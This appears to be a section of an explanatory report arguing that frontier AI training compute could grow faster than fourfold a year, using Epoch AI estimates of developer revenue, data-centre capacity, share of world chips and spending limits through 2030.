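### The case for faster growth

The leading developers' revenue has grown faster than their compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach at least 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI thinks this would mean another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing power.

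A developer can get part of that growth from chips that others use now. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since rented an entire data centre from a competitor, SpaceX. If one developer raised its share of the world's AI compute from 10% to 30% over four years while the total grew 2.5x a year, its own compute would grow 3.3x a year.

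The largest run could grow faster if it used a larger share of the developer's chips. OpenAI probably had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, so Astra's reported cluster was only about 6% of the total. If a developer's stock of H100-equivalents grew 3.3x a year, and run length and utilisation stayed the same, raising that share to 14% by 2030 would be enough for training compute to grow 4x a year from Astra's level. Growth of 5x a year would require a share of 33%.

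Growth could exceed 5x a year for a while. If Meta used all of Hyperion for a 100-day training run at the start of 2028, the run would take about 17 times as much compute as Astra, assuming the same utilisation and number format. That would be growth of almost 6x a year. Using half the site would give just under 4x a year.

A developer cannot raise its share of the world's chips indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the stock and grow 4x a year while the stock grows 3x, they will use about 80% within five years. For them to keep growing 4x a year after that, the world's spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year. Even just doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world economy. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed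 up economic growth dramatically.
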